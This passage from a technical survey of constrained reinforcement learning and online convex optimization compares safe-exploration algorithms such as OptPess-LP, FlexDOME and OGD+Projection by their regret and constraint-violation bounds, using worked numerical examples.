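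3. If λ = 0 fails, it repeatedly halves the interval between a weight that fails and one that passes, and then plays the policy for the passing weight.

The search takes a number of halvings roughly proportional to H, and the computing time does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm plays only the baseline or policies that have passed the test, so every episode is safe with high probability.

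The proof that the algorithm doesn't play the baseline for too long is less direct than for OptPess-LP. Kitamura and colleagues show that once the learner is confident enough about the baseline's cost, the policy for the largest λ passes the test. Each baseline episode in which the learner is not yet confident enough reduces the uncertainty, so the number of such episodes is at most of order d³H⁴ log(KH/δ)/(τ − c0)². The largest term in the regret bound is of order H⁴√(d⁵K)/(τ − c0).

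These bounds are an advantage only if a few features describe the problem well. With 5 features, 10 steps and a slack of 1, the baseline phase takes on the order of 1.25 million episodes, regardless of the number of states. But if every state-action pair has its own feature, the example with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 features, and the baseline phase grows to 1.25 billion episodes.

Kitamura and colleagues point out that the factor 1/(τ − c0)² in the baseline phase is unavoidable because of a lower bound that Pacchiano and colleagues proved for bandits, which are CMDPs with one state and one step. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the bound can be improved, but they cite an analysis by Vaswani and colleagues that suggests some of the extra dependence on H and d may be inherent in the problem.

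The search over λ also limits the method to one constraint. The search relies on a larger λ making the policy safer, which holds when the value estimates are exact. With two constraints, there are two weights, and raising one may make the policy worse on the other constraint.

### Small steps away from the budget

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid estimating the dynamics at all. Their learner adjusts the parameters of a policy in small steps, starting from a strictly safe one, to increase

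V_r(π) + η log(τ − V_c(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm is a *barrier*, because it falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. Each step follows the gradient, which weighs a change in cost by η/(τ − V_c(π)). With η = 0.1, the weight is about 0.17 when the slack is 0.6 and about 17 when the slack is 0.006, so the learner turns away from the budget as it gets close.

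A long step could still jump over the barrier, so the method shortens its steps as the slack shrinks. It also needs enough sampled episodes before each step to estimate the cost and the gradients accurately. Every policy used during learning is then safe with high probability. Under technical conditions on the class of policies, reaching a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, so halving ε can require 64 times as much data. This guarantee is about how good the policy eventually becomes, so it can't be compared directly with a regret bound.

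### Several objectives or constraints

Li and colleagues extend zero violation to learners with several objectives, again starting from a strictly safe policy. In a method like OptPess-LP, each extra constraint adds an inequality to the linear program. The baseline needs slack in every constraint, because any mixture with a new policy has to fit within all the budgets. The smallest slack determines how quickly the learner can explore. In the example with 10 states, if the baseline had a slack of 1 in one constraint and 0.1 in another, the learner would need a baseline phase of order 5 billion episodes, even if the second constraint had no effect on which policy is best.

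### What each assumption contributes

OptPess-LP's safety depends on the baseline being safe, but not on the learner having the right value for the baseline's cost. That value, c0, is used only in the threshold in step 3 and the reward bonus in step 4. If c0 is wrong, every policy the learner plays is still safe, but it may explore badly or not at all. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the baseline really costs 0.9, but the designer enters 0.5. The threshold is then 0.75. On the good event, the baseline's inflated cost is never below 0.9, so the learner plays the baseline forever. Setting c0 to an upper bound on the baseline's cost avoids this problem, as long as the bound is below the budget.

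The learner can find such a limit by running the baseline and averaging its cost. Liu and colleagues stop when the estimated slack is three times the confidence radius, which leaves at least half of the true slack. They bound the number of episodes this takes by 16 log(2K/δ)/(H(τ − c0)²) + 1, which is about 43 in the example. That seems too low, because its error rate suits the average cost per step, but the budget applies to the episode's total cost. If an episode's observed cost can be anywhere from 0 to H, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 8H² log(2K/δ)/(τ − c0)², or about 21,000 episodes, which is still tiny compared with the baseline phase that follows.

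A baseline with no slack prevents exploration here, as it does in bandits. The threshold in step 3 would equal the baseline's true cost, and the baseline's inflated cost would never fall below that threshold.

The episodes must also reset. The learner knows that the baseline is safe from the usual starting point with a full budget, but it doesn't know the baseline's cost from a place the baseline never visits. A robot that has entered the loading bay can't assume that following its corridor policy from there will cost 0.4. OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid this problem by following one policy for the whole episode and then returning to the start. Their proofs would not apply if the robot ran continuously or if damage from one trip carried over to the next.

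Finally, the learner's confidence sets must cover every way its model can be wrong. OptPess-LP and both versions of DOPE therefore need a complete list of states, and the transition probabilities must stay the same from one episode to the next. In the linear model, the features must describe the dynamics exactly. More data will not make up for a missing state or feature, just as it could not correct for the robot's faulty sensor.

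## Bounded violation when a safe policy exists but is not known

A learner that knows a safe policy can play it while learning which others are safe. Without one, it may violate the constraint in its first episode, even if a safe policy exists. Suppose the robot has a budget of 1 and faces two unfamiliar routes. It knows that one has an expected cost of 0.4 and the other an expected cost of 2, but not which is which. If it takes the left route with probability p, its expected cost is either 0.4p + 2(1 − p) or 2p + 0.4(1 − p). These add up to 2.4, so at least one of them is 1.2 or more. Every first policy is therefore unsafe in at least one of the two cases, so no learner can guarantee zero violation with probability above 1/2 in both.

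For this case, Liu and colleagues aim to keep the total violation below a fixed limit, however long the run is. Their learner is given the budget τ and the expected cost c0 < τ of some policy, but not the policy itself. The value of c0 might come from an audit of a similar building. It can be higher than the lowest achievable cost. If the safest policy costs 0.3, mixing it with a higher-cost policy can give one that costs exactly 0.4, so c0 = 0.4 is also valid.

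### A price on cost

The algorithm belongs to the Lagrangian family, which penalizes cost with a weight λ and adjusts λ after every episode. This approach is also called *primal-dual* learning because the learner alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable).

This procedure can start from any policy, safe or not. It also takes little computation. Once the cost is weighted and subtracted from the reward, the planning problem has no constraint, and the learner can solve it by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step of the episode.

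The robot swung between the lobby and the loading bay under this method because the penalty was fixed. With a fixed penalty, a mixture of two routes scores the weighted average of their separate scores, so it can never beat the better route. At a penalty of 3.33 the two routes and all their mixtures tie, and at any other penalty a single route wins. The best safe policy is a mixture, so no fixed penalty makes the robot prefer it to both routes.

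### OptPess-PrimalDual

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the oscillation but makes the learner aim below the budget. In each episode k, it does the following:

1. It raises each estimated reward and lowers each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β, where β is the confidence radius.
2. It finds the policy with the highest estimated reward minus λ/η_k times estimated cost, where η_k = (τ − c0)H√k.
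3. It changes λ to max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε_k − τ).
4. It plays the policy and records what happens.

The *safety margin* ε_k tightens the constraint to V_c(π) + ε_k ≤ τ. OptPess-LP was pessimistic about the cost of each state and action, whereas this algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost and relies on the margin for all its caution. The margin is

ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) × (L_k + 1)/√(k L_k), where L_k = ln(16S²AHk/δ).

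It falls roughly as 1/√k. The odd-looking formula has a simple running sum: over K episodes, the margins add up to about 10H²√(S³AK L_K).

The violation bound follows from keeping accounts on λ. Each update adds at least the estimated cost plus ε_k minus τ, so the sum of estimated cost minus τ over the run is at most the final λ minus the sum of the margins. True costs exceed the optimistic estimates by some estimation error. Therefore

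signed violation ≤ estimation error + final λ − sum of the margins.

Ignoring slower-growing terms, the estimation error is at most 8H²√(S³AK L_K) and the final λ is at most 8H²√K. The margins cover the estimation error with 2H²√(S³AK L_K) to spare, which exceeds the bound on λ when S³A L_K > 16, as it is in all but the tiniest problems. The terms that grow with K therefore cancel, and the signed violation has an upper bound independent of K.

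Aiming below the budget sacrifices some reward. A policy that plays the unknown safe policy with probability ε_k/(τ − c0) and the best policy otherwise meets the tightened constraint and loses at most Hε_k/(τ − c0) in reward. Summing this loss over the run gives regret of order H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c0), the same leading term as for OptPess-LP. The safe policy appears only in this proof, and the learner never has to identify it.

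### When the violations happen

The tightened constraint may be impossible to meet while the margin ε_k is larger than the slack, so the proof handles the early episodes separately. It assumes the largest possible excess, H − τ, in every episode until ε_k has fallen to half the slack. There are on the order of H⁴S³A/(τ − c0)² such episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. When the slack is at most 1, this is also the order of the bound on OptPess-LP's baseline phase, in which the learner plays a known safe policy. A learner that doesn't know a safe policy may violate the constraint during these early episodes.

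The constants are also large. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a slack of 1 and δ = 0.01, the margin starts at about 150,000, although an episode's total cost is at most 10. The margin takes about 220 billion episodes to fall to 0.5, and until then the bound is no better than the largest possible violation. Halving the slack roughly quadruples that number of episodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes, but they ran no experiments to measure by how much.

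These early violations happen because the learner is searching for a way to satisfy the constraint, not because it is pursuing reward. A very large margin raises λ quickly, so the learner soon chooses actions almost entirely for their low estimated cost. But its cost estimates are optimistic, so they are lowest for the actions it knows least about, and it breaks the constraint by trying them.

### Why the accounting fails for positive-part violation

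The sum of the margins can offset the sum of the errors only if cautious episodes can cancel unsafe ones, which positive-part violation does not allow. Suppose the robot knows all its routes and tightens its budget from 1 to 0.9. Its average cost then settles at 0.9, which means it takes the bay on 22% of trips instead of 33%. The signed total falls by 0.1 per trip. But every trip through the bay still exceeds the real budget by 0.6, so the positive-part violation only drops from 0.2 to 0.13 per trip.

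Preventing all violations in this example would require a margin of 0.3, and the robot would then never use the bay. If the margin shrinks towards zero, the robot starts using the bay again. The margin can keep every episode safe only if the policy stops oscillating.

### FlexDOME

FlexDOME, designed by Zuo and colleagues, both damps the oscillation and keeps the margin larger than the remaining error in each episode. Like OptPess-PrimalDual, it needs a value for the slack, here called ρ, but not a policy that attains it.

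The damping comes from two terms added to the objective, both with a weight w_t that shrinks over time. One rewards the policy for its *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. With this term, a value of λ can make one particular mixture of choices the best policy. For example, if the robot chooses only between the lobby and the bay and the weight is 0.5, a λ of about 3.72 makes it best to take the bay on exactly a third of trips. The other term penalizes the square of λ, which makes the effect of old violations fade. FlexDOME also changes its policy gradually, by scaling up the probabilities of actions that look good, instead of jumping to the best policy for the current λ.

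These terms distort the solution slightly. In particular, the penalty on λ lets the policy settle a little above the tightened budget. The margin has to cover this as well as the errors of learning. After an initial period, the excess over the budget in episode t is at most

max(0, H^(3/2)√(2Φ_t) + 4Hw_t/ρ − ε_t),

where Φ_t measures how far the current policy and multiplier are from the solution of the damped, tightened problem. The bound on the term with Φ_t has three parts. The effect of the starting point shrinks as t^(−1/2), the error from taking finite steps as t^(−1/3), and the error from estimating the environment as t^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors. Zuo and colleagues set both w_t and the margin to shrink as t^(−1/6), with a constant and a logarithmic factor that make the margin large enough. From some episode onwards the margin exceeds everything else in the expression,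 and every later policy is safe.

Only the episodes before that point add to the positive-part violation, so the total is constant apart from logarithmic factors. But the slowly shrinking margin reduces reward by up to Hε_t/ρ in each episode. The sum of t^(−1/6) over T episodes is about 1.2T^(5/6), so regret is of order T^(5/6), even when good episodes can't cancel bad ones.

The paper also proves that the last policy is safe and within order ε of the best reward after about ε^(−4) log(1/ε) updates, with step sizes chosen for that ε. This would let an engineer deploy the final policy instead of an average over training. However, the proof in the appendix assumes that the learner already knows the environment, so it doesn't account for estimation error.

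### What the experiments tested

Zuo and colleagues ran FlexDOME for 80,000 episodes on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, using five random seeds. Each action gave a reward of 0 or 1, and the constraint required a minimum expected number of steps without reward. The constraint therefore capped the expected total reward, and any policy that reached the cap exactly was optimal. The threshold was fixed in some runs, while in others the learner received only noisy samples of it.

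FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero throughout, so its cumulative violation barely grew. A plain primal-dual method and an earlier damped method by Kitamura and colleagues both oscillated, and their violations kept growing. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the earlier damped method. When Zuo and colleagues removed the damping terms, the oscillations returned, which supports their explanation of what the margin needs to work.

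The experiments used the theorem's margin multiplied by 0.00001. Without that scaling, even with the largest slack that the problems allow, the margin would be about 4,900 after 80,000 episodes, although the constraint value can't exceed 5. It would take more than 10^27 episodes to fall to half the slack. The scaled margin starts at about 0.26 and ends near 0.05, which is a sensible amount of caution. The experiments therefore support the design, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the margin they used.

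### What near-constant violation costs in reward

Several other algorithms bound positive-part regret and positive-part violation without requiring a known safe policy. The table lists the rates Zuo and colleagues give for them and the values of those rates at a million episodes, omitting all constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Regret | Positive-part violation | Guarantee for the last policy |
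|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues (2025), Zhu and colleagues (2025) | √T: 1,000 | √T: 1,000 | no |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | T^0.93: 380,000 | T^0.93: 380,000 | yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | T^(6/7): 139,000 | T^(6/7): 139,000 | yes |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6): 100,000 | constant | yes |

FlexDOME improves on both of the other algorithms that have a guarantee for the last policy. Whether it is better than the √T methods depends on how harmful violations are. Over a million episodes, FlexDOME loses about 100 times as much reward as they do, but it removes a violation of order 1,000. At these rates, it is the better choice only if a unit of violation does at least 100 times as much harm as a unit of lost reward. This break-even ratio grows with the number of episodes T, at a rate of about T^(1/3).

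Near-constant violation can be achieved with less regret. Zuo and colleagues credit another 2025 algorithm, by Stradi and colleagues, with near-constant positive-part violation and ordinary regret of order √T, although its convergence guarantee covers only the average policy. FlexDOME's high regret comes from how it damps the oscillation, and the paper notes that changing the schedules alone can't reduce the regret to order √T.

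### Finding a safe policy first

Li and colleagues achieve constant violation more directly. Their learner first searches for a strictly safe policy without considering reward, then uses that policy as the baseline for an algorithm with zero violation.

With a single constraint, this *estimation phase* amounts to learning to minimize cost. With several, one algorithm puts more weight on the constraints that have had the least slack so far, while another learns a policy to reduce the weighted cost. The phase ends when the total observed slack on every constraint passes a threshold that grows roughly as √t. If the largest available slack is ρ, the learner gathers about ρt of slack in t episodes, less an error of order √t. The total must therefore pass the threshold eventually, after a number of episodes of order

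(H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ²

for n constraints on whole episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

At the start of each episode, the new baseline randomly picks one of the policies played so far, some of which may be unsafe. If the robot has taken the corridor, the lobby and the bay ten times each, the average expected cost is 0.9, so choosing among those trips at random is safe with a slack of 0.1. The stopping rule is stricter and ensures, with high probability, that the estimated slack is at least half of ρ. If the corridor is the safest route, ρ is 0.6, so the average expected cost has to fall to 0.7 or below before the phase can end.

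The total positive-part violation is at most H times the length of the phase, and every policy after the phase is safe. For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a ρ of 1, the phase lasts on the order of 5 million episodes, so the violation is at most on the order of 50 million. These figures leave out constants. When constants are also left out for OptPess-PrimalDual, its figure is 50 million episodes rather than 220 billion.

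Because the two tasks are kept apart, the learner knows when the dangerous phase is over, so an operator could supervise the robot closely until then. The stopping rule also uses only observed costs, so the learner does not need to know ρ, unlike OptPess-PrimalDual and FlexDOME. But the guarantee holds only if the run is long enough for the phase to finish, and a designer who doesn't know ρ can't work out beforehand how long that is. The final policy's reward, measured by a score that combines the objectives, falls short of the best by order 1/√T. FlexDOME's average shortfall is of order T^(−1/6).

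### Relaxed and strict feasibility

If only the final policy matters, a natural measure is the number of episodes needed to find a good one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) compares two standards for a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Under *relaxed feasibility*, its cost may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, its cost must be within the budget. The learner is given the rewards and costs, but not the dynamics or a safe policy.

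Ignoring logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes are of order

SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility, and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility.

The relaxed figure does not depend on the slack, and it matches a lower bound for problems with no constraint, so a constraint does not make the problem harder if small violations are acceptable. The strict figure also matches a known lower bound, which holds even for a learner that can sample any state and action it chooses.

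Strict feasibility takes (H/ρ)² times as many episodes as relaxed feasibility because it needs a safety margin. A fixed margin of Δ can reduce reward by up to HΔ/ρ. To keep that loss below ε/2, the margin can be no larger than ρε/(2H), and the learner has to estimate costs accurately enough for that margin to cover its estimation error. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so making it H/ρ times smaller takes (H/ρ)² times as many. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, relaxed feasibility takes on the order of 5 million episodes. Strict feasibility takes 500 million with a slack of 1 and 50 billion with a slack of 0.1.

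"Strict" here describes only the policy that the algorithm returns, and the policies it plays during training may violate the constraint. The returned policy is chosen at random from all of them, so cautious episodes late in training offset unsafe ones at the start. Liu, Li and Yang also count only episodes, not computation. For ε = 0.1 in the example, each round of planning takes on the order of 100 million primal-dual updates.

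### When there are no resets

All these methods assume that every episode begins from the usual starting point. A radio transmitter that trades power against delay may instead run continuously, so its constraint applies to the long-run average. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies this case. The learner knows the reward and cost functions and the slack γ, but not the dynamics or a policy with that slack. It also needs to know how much the best policy's accumulated reward and cost depend on the starting state. The environment must be *weakly communicating*, meaning that, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the learner can get from any state to any other.

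Changing the Lagrange multiplier during learning causes larger errors when the environment never resets. A common approach divides the T steps into blocks of H steps and plans for each block as if it were an episode. This loses a roughly constant amount per block, or order T/H in total, so longer blocks reduce the loss. But if the learner updates the multiplier only between blocks, its slow response adds an error of order √(HT), which grows with block length. Setting H = T^(1/3) balances the two errors, making both of order T^(2/3). This was the best known rate for an efficient algorithm in this setting. Earlier methods reached √T, but they had to solve planning problems with no known efficient algorithm.

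Yu, Bae and Lee avoid the moving price by making the running violation part of the state. Let z be the sum of cost minus budget so far. At each step, the learner receives

reward + Φ(z) − Φ(next z),

where the penalty Φ is zero for negative z, rises as a quadratic until z reaches √T, and then continues as a straight line with slope 2/γ. The slope acts as the price. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it is 10 when z is 50 and stays at 20 once z passes 100. The price still varies, but it is now a fixed function of the state, and the learner knows exactly how its actions change z. An algorithm for ordinary, unconstrained problems can therefore do the rest.

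Over a whole run, the intermediate penalties cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final z. An extra unit of violation can add at most about 1/γ in reward, which is half the maximum penalty per unit, so letting z rise far above √T does not improve this total. Both regret and signed violation are of order √T. At a million steps, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

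This guarantee is weaker than bounded violation, because the total violation may keep growing. It also lets the learner carry over unused budget, so if z has fallen to −500, the learner can exceed the budget by a total of 500 before it incurs any penalty.

In a simulation of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, the new algorithm had lower regret and violation than the earlier efficient method, and both grew more slowly than the number of steps. One of the other methods had negative regret because it allowed violation to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

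## Constraints that are revealed only after the learner acts

In the problems so far, the costs stay the same between rounds apart from noise, so old data help predict the next round's costs. *Online convex optimization* drops that assumption. In each round t, the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set X of diameter D, and only afterward sees a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t. Here g_t(x) is the cost of x minus the budget, so x is safe if g_t(x) ≤ 0. Both functions are convex and have slopes of at most G, but they are otherwise arbitrary, and an adversary may choose them after seeing x_t.

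Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single point chosen in hindsight. When there are no constraints beyond X, the standard method is *online gradient descent*. After each round, the learner takes a short step downhill on the latest loss. If the step leaves X, the learner *projects* back to the nearest point of X. The regret over T rounds is of order √T, and no method can improve on that order in general.

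Suppose the radio transmitter from the bandit example earns a reward equal to its power x, again between 0 and 1. The limit b_t depends on who else is using the channel, and the transmitter learns it only after sending. A power of 0 is always allowed. Any positive power might exceed the next limit, however high the earlier limits were, so a transmitter that guarantees zero violation must always stay silent. If every limit is 0.5, it forgoes a reward of 0.5 in each round. Most work in this area therefore bounds the total violation instead.

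### Fixed constraints and the cost of projection

The first algorithms of this kind violated constraints that were known exactly, in order to avoid projecting onto the set those constraints define. When there are many constraints, projection requires solving an optimization problem in every round. In *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, Yu and Neely (2016) estimate that one iteration of a standard solver takes between n² and n³ operations for n variables. With 1,000 variables, that is between a million and a billion operations, and each projection takes several iterations.

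In *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011), Mahdavi and colleagues project only onto a simple set, such as a box, and limit the signed violation of the other constraints. Over T rounds, their main algorithm has regret of order √T and signed violation of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, these are about 1,000 and 31,600 after a million rounds. A variant aims for g(x) ≤ −γ instead of g(x) ≤ 0. This safety margin eliminates the long-run violation but raises regret to order T^(3/4).

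Yu and Neely kept regret at order √T and reduced the signed violation to a constant. Their algorithm multiplies the constraint by T^(1/4) before adding it to a running total Q, which it uses as the weight on the constraint. As with other Lagrangian methods, the signed violation is at most the final Q divided by T^(1/4). Under the Slater condition, Q stays of order T^(1/4), so this bound is a constant that grows as the slack shrinks.

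Yuan and Lamperski prove a bound of order T^(1−β) on the sum of squared violations, with regret of order T^max(β, 1−β), where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, both are of order √T. A bound on the squares also limits the total positive-part violation, because the sum of T numbers is at most √(T × the sum of their squares). At β = 1/2, this gives a bound of order T^(3/4), the same order that Mahdavi and colleagues obtained for the signed total.

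A learner can satisfy a fixed constraint in every round without knowing it in full. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, the learner sees the constraint's value and slope only at the points it plays, yet it never violates the constraint and has regret of order √T. The guarantee includes the first round, so the learner has to start from a point known to be safe.

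### Why the benchmark must meet every round's constraint

When the constraint changes, it matters which fixed point the regret compares the learner with. A natural choice is the best point whose *average* cost over the run is within budget. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, showed that no learner can match this benchmark in general. Their example is a small game in which the average cost must not exceed 0. The learner chooses an action without knowing whether the round will be calm or busy:

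| | Calm round | Busy round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious action | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The opponent plays busy rounds until the learner's share of bold actions has fallen to 3/4, then plays an equal number of calm rounds and starts again. If the share stays above 3/4, the busy rounds never end, and the learner's average cost ends up at 0.5 or more. If the share does fall to 3/4, then even a learner that is bold in every calm round will have been bold in at most 7/8 of all rounds by the end of the cycle, so its average reward is at most 7/8. Half of all the rounds have by then been busy, so a learner that was always bold would have met the limit exactly and earned 1 per round. If a cycle ends after 8,000 rounds, the regret is at least 1,000.

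During a long busy spell, the learner cannot tell whether calm rounds will follow. Mannor and colleagues also show that, with one constraint, the highest reward a learner can guarantee is the largest convex function that lies below the hindsight reward, where both are functions of the share of busy rounds. In the game, this guarantee is 1 minus that share. When half the rounds are busy, the learner can guarantee 0.5 per round, compared with 1 in hindsight.

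Most later work therefore uses a weaker benchmark and assumes that at least one fixed point satisfies the constraint in *every* round:

there is a point x* in X with g_t(x*) ≤ 0 for all t = 1, …, T.

Regret then compares the learner with the best such point. In the game, a mixture that is bold half the time has an expected cost of at most 0 in both calm and busy rounds. It earns only 0.25 per round when half the rounds are busy, so it is a much easier target. Unlike the Slater condition, the assumption does not require slack, but one unusual round can make the benchmark very poor. If the transmitter's limit is 0.8 in every round except one, when it is 0.1, the benchmark is a constant power of 0.1.

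Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, propose a compromise in which the learner is compared against a fixed decision that meets the budget over every window of K rounds. Setting K to one gives the per-round benchmark, and setting K to the length of the run gives the average benchmark that Mannor and colleagues ruled out.

### Folding past violations into the loss

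With the per-round benchmark, the best bound on positive-part violation for general convex losses stood at order T^(3/4) until 2024. Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, then reduced it to √T log T while keeping regret at order √T. Their method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by adding a penalty to each loss. Measuring losses and violations in units of 2GD, it does the following in each round:

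1. It plays x_t and observes f_t and g_t.
2. It adds the excess, max(0, g_t(x_t)), to a running total Q.
3. It forms the combined loss f_t(x) + w × max(0, g_t(x)), where w = λ exp(λQ) and λ = 1/(2√T).
4. It takes a gradient step on the combined loss and projects onto the simple set X. The steps get shorter as the gradients add up.

The weight w grows exponentially with past violation. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it starts at 0.005 and reaches 1 when Q is about 1,060.

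The proof is short. Let Φ(Q) = exp(λQ) − 1, whose slope is the weight w. In each round, Φ rises by at most w times the new excess. The benchmark x* never pays a penalty, because it satisfies every constraint. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

Φ(Q) + regret ≤ regret of gradient descent on the combined losses.

After t rounds, the right-hand side is at most √t + w√t, and w√t is at most half of exp(λQ). Rearranging,

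½ exp(λQ) + regret ≤ √t + 1.

The exponential is positive, so regret is at most √t + 1. Regret is also at least −t/2 in these units, so exp(λQ) is at most about t, and Q is at most of order √T log T.

With GD = 1, no round can exceed its limit by more than 1, so the total violation can't exceed the number of rounds. The full bound on violation is about 4,200 after 10,000 rounds and 61,000 after a million, the latter being 6% of the largest possible total. The bound falls below the largest possible total after about 1,100 rounds, far sooner than the bounds for CMDPs do, because those also have to cover unknown dynamics.

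The value of λ depends on the length of the run, so the violation bound at an early round is no better than the bound for the whole run. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, fix this by shrinking λ over time and scaling Q up to compensate. Their bounds on regret and violation are both of order √t at every round t, apart from logarithmic factors.

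A designer can reduce constraint violation by accepting more regret. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) achieves regret of order √T + T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on dimension. At β = 3/4 and a million rounds, regret is on the order of 32,600 and violation on the order of 32. The general version requires on the order of T^d computation per round in d dimensions, but the paper also gives an efficient version for smooth functions.

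### Projecting onto the constraints seen so far

The penalty method remembers how much it has violated but not which points the constraints have ruled out. Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, use that information. Their algorithm, known as OGD+Projection, keeps the set S_t of points that satisfy every constraint up to round t. In each round, it does the following:

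1. It plays x_t, observes f_t and g_t, and removes from the set every point with g_t(x) > 0.
2. It takes a gradient step on f_t, with a step size that shrinks as 1/√t.
3. It projects the result onto the old set S_{t−1} and then onto the new set S_t, which gives x_{t+1}.

The learner's point satisfies all the old constraints, so it can only break a new one. The violation is at most G times the distance from the point to the new set. In one dimension, each violation shortens the interval of allowed points by at least that distance, so the total violation can't exceed GD. If the transmitter starts at full power and the first limit is 0.7, it exceeds the limit by 0.3 and never uses more than 0.7 again. Its total violation is at most 1, however long the run. Vaze and Sinha found a one-dimensional problem in which the penalty method's violation does grow as √T log T.

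In two dimensions, a cut can remove a long, thin sliver and leave the set nearly as wide as before, so width alone doesn't bound the violation. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, track the set's perimeter and its area together. Suppose the learner's point lies a distance p outside the new set, and the old set has width w along the line of the cut. Then:

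- the area falls by at least pw/2;
- the perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

If w is smaller than p, the perimeter falls by at least 0.6p. The initial perimeter is limited, so these cuts add only a constant to the sum of the distances p. If w is larger, the perimeter may fall by only about p²/w, but the area falls by at least pw/2, so the product of the two losses is at least of order p³ regardless of w. The perimeter and area can each shrink only by a limited total amount, so the sum of the distances over T rounds is largest when the cuts are equal, which makes it of order T^(1/3). The full bound is 4GD T^(1/3). With GD = 1 and a million rounds, this is 400, compared with 61,000 for the penalty method.

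Sarkar and Sinha then proved in 2026 that the violation is of order √T in any dimension d, but the constant can grow as fast as d^(d/2), which is 100,000 for d = 10. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, replace this factor with one of order √(d log d), or about 5 for d = 10, with a different algorithm. It keeps a point z_t that satisfies every constraint so far and plays it in the next round. The violation in a round is then at most G times the distance from the old point to the new one. To keep the total distance small, the algorithm uses an existing method for staying inside a shrinking set with little movement, and resets it whenever the losses get too high.

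How much of OGD+Projection's violation is unavoidable? Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, construct problems in which it is at least of order

T^((d−1)/(2d)).

The losses steer the learner from one point to the next on a sphere, and each new constraint cuts off the point the learner has just reached. The cuts are shallow enough that the other points remain feasible. Once the learner has visited all the points, the process repeats on a slightly smaller sphere. In two dimensions, this gives a lower bound of T^(1/4) on the violation, which disproves a conjecture the same researchers made a few months earlier that it would stay constant. The exponent rises to 1/3 in three dimensions and approaches 1/2 as the dimension d grows.

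This lower bound applies only to OGD+Projection. For algorithms in general, the March paper by Balasundaram and colleagues gives a lower bound on violation of order √d, alongside regret of order √T. That bound does not rule out another algorithm with constant violation in any fixed dimension.

| Method | Regret | Positive-part violation | Violation at a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
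| Penalty method | √T | √T log T | 13,800 |
| Penalty method's successor, with β = 3/4 | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| OGD+Projection, two dimensions | √T | between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3) | 32 to 100 |
| OGD+Projection, ten dimensions | √T | between T^0.45 and √T | 500 to 1,000 |

These rates do not account for computing time. The penalty method projects onto the simple set X, whereas OGD+Projection projects onto a set that may have 10,000 constraints after 10,000 rounds. OGD+Projection therefore loses the reduction in computation that led Mahdavi and colleagues to allow violations.

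### Random constraints and noisy readings

If the constraints are random draws from a fixed distribution, requiring the benchmark to satisfy every one of them is too strict. Suppose the transmitter's limit is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. A power of 0.5 meets the limit on average, but only powers up to 0.2 meet it in every round. A method with low regret against 0.2 may still lose 0.3 per round against 0.5. The penalty method's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the stronger benchmark, which only has to meet the limit on average.

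Earlier algorithms for random constraints could match the stronger benchmark only under the Slater condition or a similar assumption. Their violation bound was of order √T/ε for a slack of ε, so a slack of 0.01 gave a bound of order 100√T. Yu and colleagues remove the slack from the bound by making the small corrections to Q described earlier. Their algorithm has expected regret of order √T and expected signed violation of order √T log T. A slightly modified version also handles adversarial constraints, with bounds of the same orders on regret against the per-round benchmark and on positive-part violation.

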